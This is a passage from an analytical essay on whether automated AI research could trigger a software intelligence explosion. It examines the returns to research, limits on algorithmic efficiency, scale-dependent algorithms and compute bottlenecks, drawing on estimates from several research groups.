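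However, the researchers in the industries that Bloom's group studied were human. An improved AI model may itself be a better AI researcher, a kind of feedback that improved wheat does not give plant breeders. Bloom's evidence therefore shows a force that any feedback from AI would have to overcome, but determining which of the two is stronger requires an equation.

### The condition for acceleration

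Charles Jones introduced the standard equation in 1995 to describe productivity across a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use it for software:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers at the same time speeds up progress. Doubling research effort doubles the growth rate if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ = 0.5, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, the same effort yields half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled.

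If research effort stays constant and β is above zero, progress slows as efficiency rises. Efficiency can then improve by a steady percentage each year only if research effort also grows each year, which is what Bloom's group observed.

To bring AI into the picture, it helps to look at how much efficiency the researchers add each month rather than at the growth rate. With constant effort, that amount is proportional to A^(1−β), so a 1% rise in efficiency changes the monthly gain by (1 − β)%. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a loop from efficiency back to itself. Then they add what they call the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds more improvements. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in the other, and multiplying the two elasticities gives the strength of the loop. Progress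 accelerates without outside help when

(1 − β) + (elasticity of capability to efficiency × elasticity of monthly gains to capability) > 1

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the monthly gain divided by the current level. If a 1% rise in the level raises the gain by more than 1%, the growth rate goes up. If it raises the gain by less than 1%, the growth rate falls, even though AI contributes to every improvement.

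Suppose that β is 0.8, so the old loop has a strength of 0.2. Suppose also that 1% more efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and that 1% more capability increases the monthly gain by 1.2%. The core loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The two loops total 0.8, so progress fades. If 1% more capability increased the monthly gain by 2% instead, the core loop would have a strength of 1.0, the total would be 1.2, and progress would accelerate. Good's argument shows at most that the core loop's strength is greater than zero.

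A simpler form follows if AI does all the research and the size of its workforce rises in step with efficiency. That is a natural first guess, since on a fixed stock of chips a model that needs half the computation can run as twice as many copies. Putting A in place of I turns the equation into

growth rate of A = θ × A^(λ − β)

Now the growth rate rises with A whenever λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r, so the condition becomes r > 1. With λ = 1, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. An r of exactly 1 gives ordinary exponential growth. (This is a different threshold from the one in a reactor, where exponential growth already requires a k above 1.)

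### A worked example

If λ = 1 and the workforce grows in step with efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it. This example assumes that the first doubling takes four months, which is only slightly faster than the present trend. Epoch AI estimates a sixfold gain per year, or a doubling about every 4.6 months.

With r = 1.25, the factor is about 0.87. The doublings take 4 months, then 3.5, then 3.0, and the time per doubling halves every five doublings. The infinite series sums to 4 / (1 − 0.87), or about 31 months. With r = 0.8, the factor is about 1.19, and the doublings take 4 months, then 4.8, then 5.7, and so on without end.

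| Total gain in efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 29 months | 20 months | 15 months |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 8 years | 40 months | 23 months |
| About a million-fold (20 doublings) | 55 years | 80 months | 29 months |

The slowest case takes only about twice as long as the fastest to complete five doublings, but more than twenty times as long to complete twenty. A company that measured its own progress for a year or two might therefore struggle to tell which side of the threshold it was on. The r = 0.8 case also shows how much today's pace depends on growing inputs. At the present rate of sixfold a year, a 32-fold gain takes about 23 months, so the automated laboratory in this case starts faster than the present trend but falls behind it.

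The 31-month figure comes from the equation and is not a forecast. At r = 1.25, the twentieth doubling of efficiency would take about nine days, but training a new model from scratch can take longer. Davidson and Houlden consider a version in which developers use some of their gains to shorten training runs instead of improving models, and their broad conclusions still hold.

The example also leaves out the difficulty of doing research in parallel. If λ is 0.5 and β falls so that r is still 1.25, each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last, and the idealised total rises from 31 months to about 60. Two laboratories could therefore have the same r and accelerate at very different speeds. Earlier economic research reviewed by Erdil and colleagues found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs, so λ = 1 is a generous assumption.

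### Estimates of r

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input. If efficiency grew by 20% a year while research effort grew by 25%, r is roughly 0.8. This works only when both have grown steadily for some time. With more data, researchers can fit the whole Jones equation and allow for random jumps.

Chess is the best-measured case. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, improved continually between 2013 and 2024, and Erdil and colleagues measured how much less computation newer versions needed to play as well as older ones. They estimate r at about 0.83, slightly too low for acceleration. Yudkowsky had pointed to chess as a field where a modern program on a ten-year-old computer beats a ten-year-old program on a modern one. Chess is good evidence that software can replace hardware and, by this estimate, mild evidence that the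 process would not accelerate itself. However, the estimate depends partly on how the statistician treats the jump in efficiency in 2020, when the developers added neural networks.

The estimates for AI itself are less precise. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with ranges that run from below 1 to above 1. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. With λ = 1, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last at the bottom of that range and about 60% as long at the top.

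They put the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 60%. This figure follows from their judgement that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, and isn't further evidence for it. They gave equal weight to equal ratios, so r was as likely to lie between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. Measured that way, 58% of the range lies above 1. A slightly lower top or bottom of the range would have lowered the percentage.

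The first difficulty in estimating r is choosing how to measure research input. Suppose that efficiency triples every year. If the input is the number of researchers at the leading companies, and that also triples, r is 1. If the input is the number of people worldwide who work on machine learning, and that grows by 30% a year, r is about 4.2. These figures are invented, but Erdil and colleagues warn about this choice between narrow and broad measures and say that it matters most in young fields. Spending is no easier to use as a measure, because a company that doubles its budget may partly be bidding up salaries.

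Erdil and colleagues propose a minimal test for any measure of research input: the equation should fit the data better with it than with λ set to zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on progress. The available measures often fail this test, surely more because the data are poor than because research is ineffective. But data that show no effect of research can hardly be used to determine whether r is 0.8 or 1.25.

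The output is uncertain too, because researchers can only infer algorithmic efficiency. It may also be unclear whether the equation should apply to a measure of progress, its logarithm or its exponential, and the choice of scale changes r.

For a fixed stock of chips, the most serious weakness is that past researchers had more and more computing power for their experiments. An estimate that credits the whole of progress to people will make their work look more productive than it was. Davidson and Houlden correct for this with a further exponent, α, which measures how much of research depends on thought as opposed to experiments, so that

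r = α × λ/β

If λ/β is 1.5 and thought's share of research, α, is 60%, r is 0.9 once the chips stop growing, and the loop fades. Erdil and colleagues define r without α, so their r can be above 1 even when the loop fades on fixed chips. Correcting for α assumes that extra thought can always make up for missing experiments to some degree, and the estimate changes if it cannot.

A last difficulty is that every historical estimate describes human researchers. Later AI systems may be smarter as well as more numerous, which would make the workforce grow faster than efficiency does. Davidson and Houlden use their judgement to adjust r upwards for this. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the assumption by treating the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability as a separate term. Their rough calculation with current data suggests that the feedback is below the threshold but getting stronger.

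### How much room is left

The premise about limits determines how far an acceleration could go. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient after full automation. That is 20 to 53 doublings, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year in effective compute.

Physical limits on how much energy a computation needs and how fast signals can travel constrain chips, but they do little to narrow down how far a software-only loop could go. That depends on the smallest number of operations that could produce a given ability on existing chips, and nobody has a theory that gives that number.

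The argument usually relies on the human brain as indirect evidence. People learn to do AI research with only the computation a brain performs in a few decades. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training a system with 10²⁸ FLOP could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, which implies that a person's learning takes around 10²⁴ FLOP. The brain is evidence that learning can be this efficient in a brain, but it does not show that chips can run the same kind of learning equally well. The estimate also leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before any learning began.

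This gap depends on how much compute it takes to train the first system that could automate AI research. If it took 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁸, the system would be only 100 times less efficient than human learning by the same reckoning. Recent models have reached high capability with less training compute than outsiders assumed. This suggests that full automation would take less compute, but also that it would leave less room for further efficiency gains than advocates of a software-only loop expected.

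Most of the estimated room for improvement lies beyond the level of the human brain. As Yudkowsky stressed, evolution is a clumsy designer, and an AI could learn from better-chosen data than any person meets. But raising the estimate from 4 orders of magnitude to between 6 and 16 takes guesswork. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a co-author explained that they had interviewed people about possible gains beyond the brain and asked reviewers to check the results. The co-author called the figures "especially speculative" and accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation allowed, which would give more weight to very dramatic outcomes.

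Some limits are nearer and better understood. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, optimisation can at most double its speed. An AI system that excelled at this kind of optimisation could produce rapid progress and then stop, unless it also learned to improve parts of training with more room for gains. The condition for acceleration can therefore be met for a time and later fail.

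A distant ceiling can slow progress long before anyone reaches it. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at their median of 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress stops accelerating. With a ceiling 16 orders of magnitude away, this happens after a gain of roughly 460-fold. Progress then continues at a very high but falling pace, and Davidson and Houlden expect the explosion as a whole to run for at least several orders of magnitude. With a ceiling 6 orders of magnitude away, acceleration ends after a tenfold gain, which is about as far as Erdil and Barnett thought it could go.

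## Better algorithms: how much progress came without more compute

Software improved while the supply of chips was growing, so researchers have to estimate how much software alone would have improved the models. Their estimates range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year. Much of the spread comes from differences in what each estimate counts as software and in the size of the training runs it covers.

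### What compute does not explain

As Cunningham and colleagues point out, crediting software with whatever gain extra compute does not explain resembles the way economists measure productivity.

Ho and colleagues applied the method to their benchmark-based scale. They assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability and F its training compute. The slope k shows how much capability a proportional increase in compute adds, and b stands for the quality of everything else. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. The models within a family differ in size but share a recipe, so compute should account for the differences in their scores. The average k was 0.168, which means that tripling the compute adds about 0.18 points.

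They then calculated b for the most capable models of each period and found that it rose by about 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, which is where the sixfold figure comes from. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year in all, so by this estimate slightly more than half of the progress came from software and the rest from compute.

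Because b is a remainder, it also includes gains from better data. If a company uses compute to generate synthetic text and that compute isn't counted, b includes the resulting gains too. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, because part of their ability comes from compute spent on the larger model.

Errors in F also affect b. Cunningham and colleagues warn that compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain. If outsiders believe that a model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP when it took 10²⁶, they will miss a threefold gain in efficiency. An error of the same size every year would barely affect the estimated rate of progress, because it cancels when one year's models are compared with the next, but an error that grows or shrinks over time would distort the estimate.

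The slope k is also a weak point, since it is estimated from three families of four models each. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly efficiency gain of about 4×. Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and about 20×, because if compute contributed less to progress, software must have contributed more. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from 1× (no progress) to 50×.

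### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

The standard estimate of algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 is about a threefold gain a year. It comes from a 2024 study of language models, also led by Anson Ho, that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The study covered only pretraining and ended before reasoning models appeared, so it is now mainly useful as history.

The sixfold estimate uses later models and counts whatever improves their benchmark scores, including training after pretraining. When Ho and colleagues looked at the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable ones, they found a gain of about 9× a year. The two groups often differ because a developer can reach the top of the rankings by using a lot of compute with ordinary methods.

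Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly later models match earlier ones with less compute. An informal analysis from December 2025 looked at models released since 2023 and tracked the smallest training run that had so far reached each level on a combined benchmark index. The compute needed fell 16-fold per year for the median level and nearly 60-fold in a weighted average. Rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold per year, a sign that few models determined each trend.

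A critic objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had reportedly used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models would look impressive by comparison. When the author reran the analysis without those two models, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic then withdrew the claim that the two models determined the result, but still thought the method was too sensitive to choices that should not matter. The author's overall guess for the following year was 20×, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

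| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | 2012–2023 | Pretraining | About 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Up to 2025 | Benchmark capability | About 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | Up to 2025 | Benchmark capability | About 9× (3× to 40×) |
| Catch-up analysis | 2023–2025 | Cheapest run to reach a known level | 16× to 60× |

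The catch-up figures help estimate how fast abilities spread, but they are a poor guide to a software-only loop, because a follower knows the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs. A company at the frontier with a fixed stock of chips has no leader to copy, although it can use its own larger models to train smaller ones.

### Algorithms that pay off at large scale

All of these estimates use a single number for efficiency, which implies that a method that halves the compute for a small training run also halves it for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training models. They wanted to explain the 2024 study's total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

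They began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a modern system with an older equivalent and measure how much worse the system performs. They used a transformer (the network design introduced in 2017 that most language models use) with only 3.6 million parameters, and measured how much more compute it needed after each replacement to reach the same loss of 5.3. Going back to an older way of normalising the signals inside the network multiplied the compute needed by 1.87. An older optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) multiplied it by 1.67, and an older method of telling the model where each token stands in the text multiplied it by 1.44. Changing the learning rate schedule made almost no difference.

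The combined gain was also smaller than the separate estimates implied. Multiplying those estimates, including the one for the step from an older network design to the transformer, gives 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest, by analogy, that a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates how much each new part contributed.

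They then included published estimates for improvements they had not tested. These were about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), about 3× for better data, and about 1.6× for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by the gains they had tested gives 75.8×, and the 2024 figure is about 290 times larger than that.

Most of the gap closed when they looked at larger scales. They trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. LSTMs are an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. No model could get below a loss of 1.9, and the loss above that floor fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach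 4.4. On the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage grows about sevenfold with every thousandfold increase in compute. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, an LSTM would need 352 times as much compute as an early transformer.

The other gain that grew with scale came from dividing compute differently between parameters and data. Advice from 2020 favoured spending most of any increase on more parameters. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" study found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. By Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, the old advice did little harm at the scales where its authors had tested it, but by 2023 it would have wasted enough compute to make the correction worth 3.7×. (Nobody knows how many developers had followed the old advice.)

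Everything else in the reconstruction contributed only a 2.6× gain, roughly the same at every scale. Together the three factors give about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might have brought only a 20× gain, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give for hardware. Cunningham and colleagues summarise algorithmic progress as 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier.

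Once the transformer existed, developers could raise measured efficiency simply by training larger ones, so a yearly rate of efficiency improvement can partly reflect growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues show that if developers keep a modern mixture-of-experts design unchanged and train it with ever more compute, its efficiency relative to an LSTM appears to grow by about 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold.

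A company that stopped buying chips today would already have the transformer, so only the improvements found since then matter to it. By the paper's figures, those improvements give a combined gain of roughly 3.7 × 2.6 at 2023 scale, or just under tenfold. Over the six years from 2017, that is about 1.5× a year, half the rate in the 2024 study.

The reconstruction has large uncertainties. By the usual rule of thumb, the biggest experimental run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate to tens of thousands of times more compute. Varying the difference between the two slopes by 25% gives totals from 485× to 35,860×, a range that includes the 22,000× the reconstruction was meant to explain. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Still, the two scale-dependent changes accounted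 for most of the gain in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

Most of the omissions, however, suggest that my 1.5× estimate is too low. The paper tested no changes to the data, and it covered work only up to 2023, before developers used RL to produce reasoning models. It cites an estimate that the shift to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though each answer takes more compute. My estimate therefore doesn't apply to progress since 2023.

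### If compute stopped growing

Cunningham and colleagues use a toy formula to show what scale-dependent progress could do to a software-only loop. The conventional assumption is that capability equals algorithmic efficiency times training compute, C = A × T. They replace it with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms now help only while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, the company knows methods that its training runs are too small to benefit from.

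| Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 300,000 | 90,000 |

With compute fixed at 100, the first tenfold improvement in algorithms raises capability tenfold, and the next adds nothing. After that, automated researchers could keep finding better methods forever without producing a better model. If compute then triples, capability rises ninefold. An analyst using the conventional formula would credit a threefold gain to new algorithms, even though nobody had discovered any.

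Cunningham and colleagues also suggest in reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have large runs. A company whose compute triples every year has little reason to look for a method that works best at last year's scale, and a company short of compute could not test a method that works only at a much larger scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers, or AI systems doing their work, could search for algorithms that make better use of the compute they have. Academic groups with small budgets already do this to some extent.

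There is some evidence that such a search can succeed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year towards a fixed target. Some of that gain may come from keeping chips busier rather than from needing fewer operations, and matching an old model is easier than surpassing the best one. The reply also holds only if there are good algorithms for a fixed scale still to be found. But Gundlach and colleagues found slow progress in small models while the field was mostly aiming at large ones, so their result may understate what a determined search would find.

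A fixed stock of chips can still be large. A leading company with such a stock could keep training at today's frontier scale and use every method that helps at that scale or below. It would lose only the extra benefit that its newest algorithms would have gained from larger runs.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson tries to work out the size of that loss, using invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and another in 2026 with new algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, the apparent efficiency gain is 3.3×. To remove the effect of growing compute, the company should train a model with the 2026 algorithms on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is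 2.5×.

Davidson guesses that companies compare their algorithms every few months, when compute has grown only a little since the last comparison, and concludes that scale dependence only slightly weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion. This is a fair answer to the most alarming reading of Gundlach and colleagues, whose baseline is an LSTM, which no leading company would now consider using. But even a modest correction could determine whether progress accelerates. In the invented example, the growth rate of efficiency falls by about a quarter, and so does the return to research, r. An r of 1.2 would drop to about 0.9, just below the threshold for acceleration, while an r of 2 would stay well above it. Companies could replace the invented numbers with real ones by training their new algorithms at the previous year's scale, and Davidson asks them to publish such data.

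### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

Anthropic disclosed some of its own figures in December 2026. Kaplan wrote that algorithms had improved so quickly in recent years that they were the main source of growth in capability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The company said that most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took considerably less. Kaplan also thought that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research.

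Anthropic's figure of less than 10²⁶ includes RL and other training after pretraining, as backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A total this low is strong evidence that not every advance needs a larger training run than the last. It also suggests that outsiders who overestimated the compute behind these models did not realize how efficient the training had become.

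However, another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that a model of the same quality would take about 10²⁶ with methods developed since then. He expected the company's next large pretraining run to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷. If those guesses are right, Anthropic is using better algorithms to make strong models with less compute, while still using more compute for its largest ones.

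The disclosure doesn't refute Gundlach and colleagues either. Even 10²⁵ FLOP is several hundred times the compute at which they placed the large gains of 2023, so a model trained with that much would benefit fully from algorithms that need scale. To test whether progress continues at a fixed scale, outsiders would need to know the training compute of each successive model and how much its training relied on larger models. The compute reported for one training run can leave out the compute spent on a teacher, a larger model whose outputs are used to train the smaller one.

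A single training run is also a small part of what Anthropic spends. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million, or roughly 1.4% of Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that spending went to serving customers. But Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Anthropic had more of it every year while it found these more efficient algorithms.

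## Whether research stalls without more computing power for experiments

Researchers can rarely prove on paper that a new training method works, so they have to train a model with it, which takes chips. If a company replaced its thousand researchers with a million equally capable AI systems but bought no more chips for experiments, the AI systems might achieve little more than the researchers did, because every idea might still have to be tested on the same machines.

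Sceptics of a software-only loop usually grant that better researchers would waste fewer experiments. But they argue that once the waste is gone, the pace of research depends on how many experiments the chips can run. Because ideas get harder to find, each improvement takes more experiments than the last, so progress on a fixed stock of chips slows.

AI systems that do research also need compute to run. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* guessed that a company with human researchers would make algorithmic progress about half as fast if it lost four-fifths of its compute. If AI did all the research, the commenter expected the same loss to slow progress by a factor of about 3.5, because the company would lose researchers as well as experiments.

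### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as gas heating can replace electric heating. They are complements if it can't. A bus company, for example, gains little from extra drivers without extra buses. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. For AI research, σ is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

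The usual formula is the CES production function, named for its "constant elasticity of substitution":

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here F is effective research effort, K is experimental compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

Suppose labour and compute have equal weights and start at one unit each, and labour then rises to 1,000 units while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and F is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2. If σ is 1, F is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. If σ is 2, F is about 266.

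| Research labour multiplied by | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

With σ at 0.5, no amount of labour can raise effort above 2. Any σ below 1 implies such a ceiling, though it may be high.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) put the CES formula into the Jones equation and asked when progress would explode if the number of chips stayed fixed and the AI workforce grew in step with efficiency. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, with λ greater than β, or r above 1. If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ)λ must be greater than β, so with equal weights r would have to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, which means that ideas would have to get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill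 and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

Critics of the software-only argument have used a σ of 0.7, which is one estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that value would cap software progress at about six times today's pace, assuming equal weights. Estimates from across the economy would put the cap between 2 and 100 times. But manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. The estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and critics extrapolate them over several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers might become smarter and faster as well as more numerous.

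### What the companies' own choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used in training. They assumed each company chose the cheapest mix of labour and compute for the research it wanted to do. Under that assumption, σ can be estimated from how far companies shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to wages.

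The baseline model uses raw research compute and gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour and compute are strong substitutes. By that estimate, if labour became ten times as expensive relative to compute, a company would use about 380 times as much compute per employee.

Their alternative model replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs. This gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

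The two models give different results because they define the price of an experiment differently. One uses the price of a unit of computation, which fell sharply relative to wages while the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This implies that they were using compute to replace other things. The other uses the price of an experiment near frontier size, which rose relative to wages because training runs grew so quickly. Since the companies spent a growing share on compute even as this price rose, they probably can't do without it.

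Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two answers. The baseline model is based on better data, but adding the size of training runs to the equation changes its estimate, which should not happen if the model is right. The weakest data are those on research compute. Whitfill and Wu took the ratio from one press report, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, yet that number is the input the alternative model is about. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the alternative model's nearly perfect fit is little evidence in its favour.

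The baseline result is also less secure than it looks. It fell from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but this value is below 1, although too close to 1 to be distinguished from it.

Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending shows how uncertain the one-third ratio is. Press reports gave $3 billion for training in 2024 and $1 billion for research, spread over several years. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates the two, so Epoch AI counted the research as $2 billion for the year and added it to training. Final runs made up only about a tenth of that sum, so most of the money labelled "training" must have paid for something else. An error in the ratio would not affect the estimate of σ if it were the same factor every year, but the companies have published too little to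 check whether it is.

Followers evidently still need to experiment, even though they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. Denain and Wu's figures are consistent with MiniMax needing fewer experiments for this reason, but Z.ai's split was close to OpenAI's. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar split for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

Heavy spending on experiments shows that companies find them valuable at current prices, but not that research would stall without more of them. Still, if a company divides its budget sensibly, each input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts compute at about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending and staff at one-third. It also estimates that efficiency tripled each year after late 2022, while OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold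 and its staff about 2.3-fold. These figures imply an r of about 0.96. If σ is 1 and compute stops growing, only labour's one-third share adds to research effort, and r falls to about 0.32. The same correction brings the post's estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models below 1.

That result is a serious challenge to the software-only argument because it doesn't depend on a hard ceiling. Its weak point is the assumption that σ is 1. If σ is above 1, meaning labour and compute are better substitutes, labour's elasticity rises towards 1 as labour becomes abundant, and the threefold penalty gradually disappears.

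### Getting more from the same chips

A company with abundant AI labour could run smaller experiments. If a test that uses a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run can predict the result of that run, the company can do a thousand tests with the compute of one frontier run. Researchers already make some predictions of this kind with scaling laws.

The AI researchers could also choose their experiments better. They could think longer before each test, design it to answer several questions, and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. How much this helps depends on what good ideas have in common. Cunningham's *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (2025) compares research to a search for low ground in a hidden landscape. A good thinker can work out from a few measurements where to look, but only if the landscape has some structure and the height of each point isn't random. AI research plainly has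 some structure, because experienced researchers do better than beginners. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments. The AI system picks the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes and runs the code. Together they have 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip to reach the best score they can.

Experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve. When efficiency doubles, a company can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips, and it can run twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs to the CES formula then double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is. If this holds, the condition for acceleration is again r above 1, even when labour and compute are strict complements.

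Sceptics reply that the important constraint is the number of experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Better algorithms make those runs produce better models, but a test that uses 1% of a frontier run's compute still takes as many chip-hours as before. Forethought answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world's AI compute could support has been falling for ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, and algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a σ near zero for such experiments, but Gundlach and colleagues found that part of the measured progress came from the growth of the runs themselves, which weakens it.

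The main problem with relying on small experiments is that some algorithms help only at large scale. A laboratory that tested ideas only on small models would tend to keep what *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls compute-independent advances, such as layer normalisation, and discard the rest. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the case for this kind of compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence shaky, and says automated researchers might overcome the bottleneck.

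Some discoveries made in small models carry over to large ones. The Muon optimiser came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model of 124 million parameters as fast as possible. Developers later used it to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. But one success doesn't show how many other ideas failed in larger models, or how much compute people used to find out which ones worked.

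Taking the replies together, Forethought puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0, or σ between about 0.83 and 1, and says that compute would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion. That understates the slowdown. With equal weights on labour and compute, increasing labour alone a thousandfold raises research effort about 32-fold at the top of that range and about 10-fold at the bottom. The range comes largely from a judgement that a ceiling below about 30 times today's pace is implausible. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, so the sceptics could well be right.

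### What agents do with a budget for experiments

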